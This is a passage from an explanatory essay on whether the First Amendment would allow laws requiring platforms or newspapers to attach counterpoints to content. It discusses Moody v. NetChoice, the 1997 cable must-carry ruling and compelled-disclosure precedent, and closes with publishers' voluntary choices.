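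In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. But the majority also said that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices when it selects and orders posts by its own standards, as in Facebook's main feed, even though other people write most of those posts. It said the government may not override those choices just to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. The other four justices did not join that part of the opinion and thought it was too early to decide the question.

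The majority in *Moody* did not decide whether the First Amendment protects feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the platform's own. A feed ranked only by engagement might fit that description, and a state could argue that it involves no editorial choice to protect. But most big platforms also demote some content under their own rules, so few feeds would clearly qualify.

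Supporters of a mandate can also point to a 1997 decision in which the Court upheld a federal law requiring cable companies to carry local broadcast stations. But companies had to carry those stations whatever opinions they broadcast, while a counterpoint law would apply only to items that took the opposite side. Officials or judges would have to decide what the opposite side was, and the disagreement over a third of 33 columns suggests that their decisions would often be disputed.

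Courts have allowed the government to make businesses disclose plain facts about what they sell, such as the terms of an offer. Even a law that only required labels might go further than that, because calling a Reagan Republican's column "center-left" is more a judgment than a plain fact.

None of these rulings prevents a publisher from adding counterpoints voluntarily. They protect both Soon-Shiong's decision to put replies beside his columnists' work and Bezos's decision to leave opposing views to other publishers.
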